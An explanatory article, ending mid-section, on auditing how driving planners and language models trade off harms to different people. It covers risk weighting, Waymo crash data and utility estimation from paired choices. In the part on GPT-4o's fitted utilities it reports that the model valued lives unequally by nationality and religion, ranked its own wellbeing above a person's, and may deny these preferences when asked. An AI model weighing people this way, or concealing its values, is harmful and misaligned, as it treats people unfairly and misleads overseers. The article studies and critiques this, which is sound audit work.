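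| Group | Close pass | Wide pass | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 |
| People in other vehicles | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 200 × 0.02 = 4 |
| Cyclist | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Total | 14 | 9 | 8.6 |

The cyclist bears 86% of the risk in a close pass, partly because a bicycle has no bodywork, so an auditor can infer little about the policy's weighting from one trajectory's totals. The auditor has to compare them with the totals for other trajectories the car could have taken. If the car minimises weighted risk, its choice depends on the ratio w_V / w_C, where w_V is the weight on an injury to someone in a vehicle and w_C is the weight on an injury to the cyclist. The car passes close when the ratio is above 2.25, passes wide when it is between 1.2 and 2.25, and waits when it is below 1.2. These bounds assume that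 the policy gives no weight to delay.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated both p and H for a planner they wrote by hand. A neural network predicts each road user's position as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely path, and its overlap with the car's planned position gives p. For H, they fitted a model to US crash records, with separate equations for people inside and outside vehicles. The model takes account of the area of impact and of how abruptly the collision changes each party's velocity:

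Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed

If a 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The collision therefore puts the cyclist at much greater risk than the driver, even though its probability is the same for both.

### Checking the method on planners with written weights

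An auditor can first test this method on a planner whose weights are written down. If the method cannot recover those weights, it is unlikely to find the right ones in a network where they are unknown.

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that scores many candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest score. They compared a selfish version, which minimises the car's own risk, a standard version, which ignores risk, and an ethical version, which adds up three equally weighted terms: the average risk to all road users, the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A fourth term, which gives less weight to a person's risk if they are responsible for the danger, played no part in the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

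Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The car's risk was similar under the selfish and ethical versions, but the ethical version lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The direction of the shift matches the weights. However, the check is partly circular, because the planner minimises the same risk estimates that the researchers used to judge it. The harm in simulated accidents is a more independent measure, and for pedestrians and cyclists it was similar under both versions. The researchers attribute the mismatch to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

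Recovering the size of the weights is harder than recovering their direction. In the table above, the ethical cost selects the wide pass, where everyone's risk is 3. (The worst possible harm is 0.3 in all three columns, so that term makes no difference.) The planner's formula favours whoever is at greater risk, regardless of group. But an auditor who assumed fixed weights for each group would conclude that it gives the risk to people in vehicles 1.2 to 2.25 times as much weight as the risk to cyclists. The auditor would discover the mistake only by also testing situations in which the people in vehicles are at greater risk than the cyclist.

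With two road users, the average risk plus the difference in risk equals 1.5 × the higher risk − 0.5 × the lower one. Taken literally, this means that endangering the safer person improves the planner's score, even if it helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An audit that allowed only positive weights would miss this effect, because the weight on the lower risk is negative.

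A trained policy adds another difficulty, because it may not follow the weights its designers wrote. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used reinforcement learning to train a planner called EthicAR. Training rewards good driving and is meant to keep a separate risk cost below a set limit. In ethical mode the cost has the same three terms as Geisslinger's, and in selfish mode it counts only risk to the car. They trained on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested on 75 others. The table gives average risks at the strictest limit. The simpler variant lacks EthicAR's memory of earlier moments, and the standard planner has no risk cost.

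| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Simpler variant, selfish | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| Simpler variant, ethical | 0.046 | 0.213 |

EthicAR's selfish cost gives other people no weight, yet their risk under it is 75% lower than under the standard planner. A car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit, so a fall in others' risk doesn't show that the policy gives them weight. An auditor can infer the weighting only from situations in which one party's risk rises as the other's falls.

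In the simpler variant, the ethical mode put others at more risk than the selfish mode did at all three limits that Li and Okhrin tried. The results varied widely between scenarios, so some of these reversals may be chance. Li and Okhrin attribute the pattern to ineffective training. If a known-answer check fails on such a policy, the auditor can't tell whether the audit or the training was at fault. A planner that applies its written weights every time it chooses a trajectory, as Geisslinger's does, makes a cleaner test.

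### Risk as other road users see it

These calculations use only the car's own knowledge. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the risk can look different to everyone else. For example, a self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may know the gap precisely, so cutting in appears safe, but the other driver, who has barely seen the car, may feel in danger.

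Their planner calculates each risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once using an estimate of the other road user's uncertainty about the car. The egoistic version minimises the first risk, the altruistic version the second, and the collective version the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, most of them at T-junctions, the collective version exposed the car to 7.45 to 8.71% more risk than the egoistic version did, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.28%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it greatly increased the risk to the car without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

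The car's behavior also depended on how well other drivers could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they couldn't.

The percentages are not an exchange rate, because 8% of the car's risk and 8% of a cyclist's may be very different numbers of injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at three levels, because there are almost no models of it. The simulated vehicles did not react to the car, so a driver's uncertainty could not cause or prevent a crash, although it can on real roads, where a startled driver may brake or swerve. To count injuries, an auditor should use one best estimate of each collision's probability and let only the harm differ between the parties. The other driver's perspective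 is better suited to measuring how much alarm a car causes.

### Average gains and individual harm

Group totals can hide the people a change harms. In the invented example, switching from close to wide passes cuts serious injuries from 14 to 9 per million situations, but injuries to people in vehicles rise from 2 to 6. This means at least 4 people are hurt who would otherwise have been fine.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of harm formally. Let Y(a) be the outcome a person would have under action a, with higher values better, and let a′ be the alternative. Action a harms the person if Y(a) < Y(a′). For people in the same observed situation x, the *harm rate* is the proportion harmed, and the *harm value* is the average loss, with everyone who is not harmed counted as zero:

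HR = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

HQ = E[(Y(a′) − Y(a)) × 1{Y(a) < Y(a′)} | x]

The term in braces equals 1 when the person is harmed and 0 otherwise.

Their illustration has four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half of the eight decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers this harm rate to a quarter. In a larger test on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy trained only for the best average outcome scored 6.06, against 3.35 for the recorded treatments. An estimated 27% of its decisions left the patient worse off than a reference treatment would have, against 38% for the recorded treatments. A version that penalised harm lowered the rate to 8%, but its average outcome was also lower, at 5.11.

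Such rates always rest on an assumption, because nobody observes the same person under both actions. If outcomes follow bell curves, with means r and standard deviations s, Li and colleagues show that

HR = Φ((r(a′) − r(a)) / σ), where σ² = s(a)² + s(a′)² − 2ρ × s(a) × s(a′)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. We cannot determine ρ from data on actual outcomes, however much we collect. If action a raises the average by 1 and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36% when ρ is 0, 13% when ρ is 0.9 and zero when ρ is 1. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of values of ρ.

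The same uncertainty applies to the cyclists in the example. Their injuries fall from 12 to 3, but some, all or none of the 3 hurt in wide passes might also have been hurt in close ones. The switch therefore harms between 4 and 9 people per million across all groups. A simulator can replay the same situation with both actions to show which simulated people the switch harms.

### Injury crashes by type of road user

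Waymo's fleet has driven far enough to compare outcomes for different road users. Waymo (2026) reported in September that injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below a human benchmark. The counts on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Selected types are:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
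| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

All of these groups fared better than the benchmark, so there is no sign in the figures that Waymo protects its passengers by endangering pedestrians or cyclists. The figures do not show which vulnerable group had the largest percentage reduction, because the plausible ranges overlap. If the benchmarks are exact, counts of 7, 9 and 8 are compatible with reductions of 84 to 97% for pedestrians, 74 to 94% for cyclists and 63 to 92% for motorcyclists. In absolute terms, most of the gain went to people in vehicles, since only 179 of the 841 injury crashes avoided would have involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

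Rear-end crashes showed the smallest improvement. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined the official reports of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

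Airbag data also suggest that Waymo's own vehicles benefited most. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% below the benchmark. Crashes that set off an airbag only in another vehicle were about 56% below it, at 0.24 per million miles against 0.55. The second comparison comes from subtracting the first kind of crash from all crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

The choice of human benchmark affects the results for some groups more than others. Waymo raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in rear-end crashes would shrink from 48% to about 23%, while the reduction for pedestrians would fall only from 93% to 89%. To match police records, Waymo also counts only crashes that involve contact with its car, so it leaves out a cyclist who swerves away from the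 car and hits a kerb.

### Exposure, skill and weighting

For any group, the number of injuries is a product of three quantities:

injuries = encounters × collisions per encounter × injuries per collision

The policy's weighting affects the last two, but so does its skill at detecting people and predicting their movements. The first depends largely on where and when the cars drive. A fleet that injures twice as many cyclists as pedestrians may leave cyclists less room, predict their movements less accurately, or encounter twice as many of them.

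Rear-end crashes show how hard these explanations are to separate. A policy that gives great weight to pedestrians will brake hard for them, and sometimes the car behind will hit it. This would produce the pattern in Waymo's data, with a large gain for pedestrians and a small one for following drivers. An attentive car with no such weighting would produce the same pattern, because its skill prevents crashes it would otherwise cause but does little about an inattentive driver behind it. The crash categories don't separate the two explanations either. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and is hit from behind, Teoh and colleagues count a rear-end crash with no pedestrian involved.

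The estimated reduction in crashes depends on the city and the choice of benchmark. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the insurance institute's study found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes reverse the order, with 71% fewer in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The two sources count different crashes over different periods. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used rates for whole urban areas.

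Waymo's cars also drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it. If half of a fleet's miles are empty, occupant injuries per mile will be about half as frequent as in human-driven cars, even if the fleet's cars crash as often and as badly.

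An auditor can compare the empty trips with occupied ones, because an empty car has no passengers to protect by putting cyclists at greater risk. If the cars leave cyclists more room when empty, on the same streets and at the same times of day, differences in exposure and skill are unlikely to explain it. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the driving network may not receive any signal of whether the seats are occupied.

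## Estimating exchange rates from choices between harms

An auditor of a driving policy can observe only the tradeoffs that occur in traffic or can be staged in a simulator. An auditor can have a language model compare any two harms that can be described in a sentence, and can ask thousands of such questions in a day. The answers yield an exchange rate only if a single ranking of the harms fits them, which can be checked with tests that economists first developed to study shoppers' choices.

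### What consistent choice requires

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If preferences over a finite list of outcomes meet both conditions, a *utility function* can represent them by giving each outcome a number such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if we doubled them all, they would represent the same preferences. Exchange rates don't depend on which of these utility functions we use. If the chooser is indifferent between one death of one kind and three deaths of another, every such function gives those two outcomes equal numbers.

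Many decisions involve dividing a budget instead of choosing between two options. In an invented example, a model spends 12 units a month on road safety. In January, preventing a cyclist injury costs 1 unit and preventing a pedestrian injury costs 2, and the model prevents 2 cyclist and 5 pedestrian injuries. In February the two costs swap, and the model prevents 5 cyclist and 2 pedestrian injuries. Each plan uses the whole budget in its own month but would have cost only 9 units in the other. If preventing more injuries is always better, January's choice implies that January's plan is better than February's, and February's choice implies the opposite.

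The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions. Let x_t be the plan chosen at costs p_t, and let p_t · x be what another plan x would have cost at the time. Then x_t is revealed preferred to x if

p_t · x_t ≥ p_t · x

and strictly so if the left side is larger. GARP requires that whenever a chain of these comparisons leads from one chosen plan to another, the second plan is not strictly revealed preferred to the first.

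Under Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them (*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, 2023). Concave means, roughly, that each further unit adds less utility than the last. An auditor who finds no violation therefore knows that at least one such function exists. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that there are usually many, and two functions that fit every observed choice can imply different exchange rates at points between those choices.

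If a finite set of budget choices fits any utility function under which every plan has a slightly better one nearby, then it also fits a concave utility function. Such choices can therefore never refute the assumption that the hundredth injury prevented counts for less than the first.

### How large a violation is

Real choosers nearly always violate GARP somewhere, so economists measure how large the violations are. The usual measure is the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), the largest factor e, up to 1, that removes the contradictions when every budget is multiplied by it. In the road-safety example, 75% of the budget is 9 units, exactly what the other month's plan would have cost, so neither choice then implies a strict preference and the CCEI is 0.75. A score of 1 means no violations. With a score of 0.95, there is a utility function that ranks every chosen plan above any alternative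 more than 5% cheaper. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that this fit is only partial, because an alternative within that 5% could still have been better.

*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) gives a general definition that allows a separate factor for each choice. The CCEI applies one factor to all choices, so its value depends on the worst contradiction, however consistent the other choices are. The Houtman–Maks index instead measures the size of the largest subset of choices that don't contradict one another.

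A high consistency score means little if the choices could not have conflicted. If the budget had doubled in February while the costs stayed the same, any choice that spent the full budget would have been consistent with January's. A useful test needs budgets that cross, so that each allows some options the other does not, and a comparison with the score that random choices from the same options would get.

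### Estimating utilities from answers that vary

Language models answer partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A *random utility model* represents this by giving each option a value that varies randomly each time the question is asked. The chooser picks the option with the higher value.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this approach to language models. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers generally asked each prompt ten times, repeated it with the two outcomes swapped, and pooled the answers from both orders. They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

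P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Suppose the means are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose x with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If both variances are 2, the same difference in means gives only 60%. The fitting software searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues first asked about a random selection, then concentrated on pairs with similar fitted utilities and few earlier comparisons.

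The *logit* model is the main alternative. It replaces the bell curve with a slightly lopsided one, the Gumbel distribution, and gives

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_x − V_y)))

where V is the systematic part of an option's utility. A difference of 0.5 gives 62%. The two models usually lead to similar rankings. The Thurstone version described above can also record that answers about one outcome are noisier than answers about another, which the standard logit cannot.

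Both models always produce numbers, so the auditor needs a way to check them. Auditors usually set aside some pairs before fitting, then predict which option the policy chose more often in each. Guessing would be right half the time. High accuracy shows that answers to some questions predict answers to others, as they should if all the answers come from one ranking. But the held-out pairs use the same list of outcomes and the same wording, so accuracy on them is not evidence of accuracy in other settings.

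### Why the order of the options matters

Some models favour whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this when they are indifferent and the prompt doesn't allow them to say so. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Pooling the answers from both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which improved accuracy on held-out pairs across a wide range of models.

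A fixed bias towards the first option would produce the same evidence, because it would also decide the choice only when the model's preference is weak. Pooling the two orders affects the estimates differently under the two explanations. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing x over y would be 1 without any bias, a 73% chance, and that being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. The model then chooses x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 55%, so a clear preference looks like near-indifference.

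*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) averages the log-odds instead of the shares. In the example, the log-odds are 4 and −2, which average to the correct value of 1. Both methods give the same indifference point, because the bias cancels when the options tie. But log-odds are infinite if all ten answers agree, so this correction works best when the auditor can read the model's probabilities directly.

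### From fitted curves to an exchange rate

To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues turned each good into a series of outcomes, such as 1, 10 or 100 lives in a given country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

N is the number of units, a_X measures how strongly utility responds to quantity, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. N₁ units of the first good are worth as much as N₂ units of the second when the curves are at the same height:

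a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂

N₂ = exp((a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ − b₂) / a₂)

If both slopes are 1 and b₁ exceeds b₂ by 0.5, then N₂ = N₁ × exp(0.5), so 1 unit of the first good is worth 1.65 units of the second at every quantity. In the table, the gap stays at 0.5 and the slopes vary.

| Slope for first good | Slope for second good | Units of the second good equal to 1 of the first | Units of the second good equal to 100 of the first |
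|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 165 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.87 | 591 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 1,218 |

The second row has no single exchange rate, because the rate per unit triples between 1 and 100 units. An auditor who reports one number for such a pair should also report the quantity it applies to. In the third row, the preference for one unit of the first good over one unit of the second is as strong as in the first row, but the rate is seven times as high. That model's preferences barely change with quantity, so it takes many units of the second good to make up a small gap. A shallow slope also magnifies errors. If the estimated gap is off by 0.1, the rate changes by about 11% when the slope is 1 and about 65% when it is 0.2.

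The curves describe outcomes that contain only one good at a time, so they don't show how the model would treat an accident that injures people of both kinds, where the weighted sums used for driving would apply.

### How GPT-4o ranked lives

In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, on 500 written outcomes ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike. Larger models chose more decisively and were less affected by the order of the options. To test transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The estimated probability of a cycle fell sharply with scale and was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model choosing by coin flip. The Thurstone model also predicted held-out answers better for larger models.

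The exchange rates attracted more concern than the consistency of the preferences. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. It ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. In a separate comparison, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

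The order of the countries in these rankings is better supported than the size of the exchange rates between them. If two countries' utility curves have the same slope, a rate of 10 to 1 requires a utility gap of 2.3 times that slope. The same rate could therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a slight one in a model that responds weakly to the number of people involved. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well, and they dropped any good whose fitting error exceeded a threshold. But a good fit doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a nearly flat curve can also fit very well.

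An auditor could avoid the curve by asking about direct trades, such as 1 life in Japan against 2, 5 or 20 in the United States, and finding where the answers switch. Mazeika and colleagues did this for money by offering models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, then fitting a logistic curve to find the sum at which each model was indifferent.

They also tested whether superficial changes altered the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options, and placing the question after long software-engineering logs. The utilities before and after each change were highly correlated, but a high correlation across very different outcomes can allow large changes in an exchange rate. If two sets of utilities, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of 0.98, a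 typical utility differs by 0.2 between them. With a slope of 0.2, a change of 0.2 in the utility gap between two countries would multiply their exchange rate by 2.7.

### Stated or revealed

Mazeika and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices, from stated preferences, which the chooser reports when asked. They describe eliciting stated preferences as their primary method, but elsewhere they call their results "revealed preferences", a term that is easy to misread here.

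Economists trust revealed preferences because the chooser gives something up, as a shopper gives up money to buy bread. GPT-4o gives up nothing by answering "A", and nobody in Japan or the United States lives or dies as a result. GARP and transitivity can still be tested on its answers, since these tests require only a record of the options offered and the one chosen. GPT-4o's answers to paired questions imply a rate of 10 to 1, which no single answer contains, but those answers are stated preferences rather than revealed ones.

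Whether an auditor can treat a model's answers as revealed choices depends on how the model is used. If a hospital acts on a model's ranking of patients, the ranking is itself the model's action, so the auditor can treat choices made in that setting as revealed. If the model drives a car or controls other software, its answers to a questionnaire at most predict what it will do.

### Moral questions on a budget

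Choices between pairs can reveal cycles, but they don't use the budget test. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied that test to the moral opinions of 39 models. Seror asked the models how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements. One was that it is acceptable to put a few people at some risk to save many lives. The others concerned withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent, and restricting autonomy for the good of society.

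Each model first answered freely and then went through 160 rounds with a budget of 12 points. In one type of round, each point of agreement with the first statement used 2 budget points, and each point of agreement with the others used 1. A model could then answer 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 or 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, but could not agree strongly with everything. In other rounds, agreement with a different statement used more points, or disagreement used up the budget instead of agreement. Each model's free answer was over budget in every round, so the model always had to compromise.

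The prompt listed 100 options drawn at random from those that met the budget. A perfectly consistent model might not find its best option on the list, so Seror didn't require a perfect score and instead compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated models that chose at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the random ones. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have scored that high on average, which suggests that some of the seven, but perhaps not all, were more consistent than chance.

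Even these seven had CCEIs of only 0.33 to 0.42, which means some of their contradictions disappear only when more than half of each budget is ignored. Seror treats the scores as a lower limit because the short lists can force contradictions, but the scores are too low to support a claim that one utility function explains the answers.

The results also fit poorly with the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters passed, while one with 405 billion did worse than most random choosers. GPT-4o, whose choices between pairs were consistent enough to yield exchange rates between countries, failed because it scored no better than 30% of the random choosers. The tasks are very different, since picking well from 100 rows of five numbers is harder than choosing between two sentences. Some models chose the first option every time. At the least, an auditor can't assume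 that a model consistent in one format will be consistent in another.

Seror went on to fit a utility function to each of the seven, with an ideal answer b and a weight a for each question:

u(q) = −½ × sum of a_s × (q_s − b_s)² over the five questions

The ideal answers all fell between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. The weights, which add up to 1, fell between 0.14 and 0.25. Seror calls most models' stances neutral, but a model that chose at random should also appear to have ideals near 2.5 and weights near 0.2, because the design treats the two ends of each scale and all five questions almost alike. The weights also measure how strongly a model's choices avoid departures from its ideal answer to each question, not exchange rates between harms.

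### Reading preferences from token scores

For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an auditor doesn't need to sample answers. Before producing each *token*, a word or part of a word, the model gives every possible token a score called a *logit*. The *softmax* rule then converts the scores u into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / sum of exp(u_j / τ) over all tokens j

The *temperature* τ controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly a logit random utility model, in which token i has the value u_i plus Gumbel noise multiplied by τ. If the prompt allows only "A" or "B", the difference between their scores can serve as the difference in utility. An auditor can read this difference directly, whereas economists who study people have to estimate it.

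The equivalence holds for any scores, even those of an untrained network, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. Within one prompt the scores always form a ranking, but that ranking may not appear in other prompts. Buchanan and Foster tested whether it does on twelve models. Each prompt offered investment portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. No option involved harm to anyone, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about how models weigh injuries.

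All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk in every test. Eight produced preference cycles, but only rarely. The models did much worse when the researchers changed something irrelevant. When two options were identical, most models still strongly favoured one position. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others shifted the odds between those two, although those odds should stay the same in a logit model with fixed utilities.

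The table gives results for five of the models. A score of 1 is perfect. The last column roughly converts the change in odds into percentage points of return, using Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how strongly each model responds to return.

| Model | Treats identical options alike | No cycles | Odds unchanged by a worse third option | Shift, in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 4.2 |
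| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.8 |

Gemma 4 has the lowest score for the third option of the twelve models. Its score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in odds, enough to turn an even chance into 94%. Llama's 0.920 corresponds to a change of only 17% in odds, but Llama responds so weakly to return that this is equivalent to about 4 points of return, more than twice as much as Gemma's. The score therefore makes models with weak preferences look better than they should. The last column matters more for an exchange rate because it shows how far the indifference point moves.

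Buchanan and Foster stress that the order of preference is fairly stable and only its strength varies, so the problem shows up mainly when options are close. In their figures for the open-weight models, position alone decided none of the 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it decided 14% of those that traded return against risk and 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated utility. This makes an auditor's job harder, because exchange rates come from these close choices. An auditor also can't detect the effect of a third option with paired questions, so a rate measured on pairs may not hold when a model ranks ten patients.

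### One exchange rate under three prompts

The portfolio experiment also produced an exchange rate, between return and risk. Buchanan and Foster modelled the utility of a portfolio as

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. The coefficient β is the return a model gives up to lower the term in brackets by 1. All twelve models were averse to risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011.

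The difference matters for some choices. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The second returns 4 points more and raises the term in brackets by 580, from 464 to 1,044, so a model is indifferent between them when β is 4 / 580, or 0.0069. Qwen 3 (14B), with a β of 0.003, should take the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, with a β of 0.011, should take the safer one.

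When Buchanan and Foster presented the same information in a more compact layout, Ministral's β fell below the threshold, to 0.0043. The β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60. A third wording gave 0.0058. Other models changed less, and Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Asking four of the models to reason before choosing also changed their estimates and increased position bias in all four. GPT-4.1's decisions about overtaking a cyclist also depended on whether the prompt allowed for reasoning. Auditors should therefore estimate an exchange rate with several prompts and report the range.

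These swings could come from the estimation method rather than the models, so Buchanan and Foster tested the method on models with known values of β. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow the formula, one with β set to 0.0001 and the other with 0.0045. On new portfolios, the method recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report, 0.000003 and 0.000017, imply that neither does. The errors of 13% and 1% are still much smaller than a 60-fold swing. The method can therefore recover a stable exchange rate that a model has been trained to follow, at least when the model's choices fit the form of the formula.

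### From consistent answers to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the consistency of the answers that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". A good fit supports the weaker conclusion that an auditor can rank the model's answers. A short program that always picks the option whose text comes first alphabetically has no aim, and it would choose an asteroid strike over a kayak. Yet its choices would be complete and free of cycles, and the Thurstone model would predict nearly all of its held-out answers.

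Rewording the outcomes would expose that program, and GPT-4o passed tests of that kind. Role-playing is a harder case. To place models on a political map, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and computed utilities for each. The correlation between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while the correlation between those for Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. One network can thus produce many different rankings, depending on a line in the prompt. The ranking that appears without such a line may describe the character the model plays by default, rather than preferences it would keep in another role.

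Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that goes beyond ranking. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as the theory of rational choice requires. Larger models also tended to value situations by their likely outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

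An alphabetical rule would not produce these results, which suggest that the answers draw on a shared set of judgements about what is good and what leads to it. But a model that had learned how a thoughtful person answers such questions would produce the same results, because the tests collect only text. To show that a model pursues an outcome, an auditor would need to see it act, for instance by giving up something else to bring the outcome about or by finding another way when the first is blocked.

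Seror concludes, more cautiously, that consistent answers may be surface-level mimicry of moral discussion, and leaves open whether they carry over into action or advice. But Seror notes that imitation can have consequences when people rely on a model for policy or medical advice. A model that ranks patients by nationality would harm the same patients whether the ranking reflects a preference or imitates the training text.

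## Whether estimated exchange rates predict behaviour elsewhere

A language model can apply the same exchange rate across thousands of paired questions and still depart from it in other settings. The rate may change when the same choice comes up inside another task, such as drafting a news article. It may also describe only what the model picks when asked to choose, and predict nothing about its other behaviour.

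### The same choice inside five tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same paired choices in five contexts. In four of them, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. A line before the question named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task. The fifth, called neutral, was the bare question that earlier studies had used. Two experiments, one on countries and one on utilities, collected over 1.2 million choices.

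The utility experiment covered 50 outcomes, including one death averted in a given region, a debt of $100 million, 100 elephants saved and a nuclear war. The researchers asked about every pair 20 times in each context, 10 in each order, and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context.

The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The correlation between the rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, and saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. But within that order, an average of 60.8% of outcomes per model had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts.

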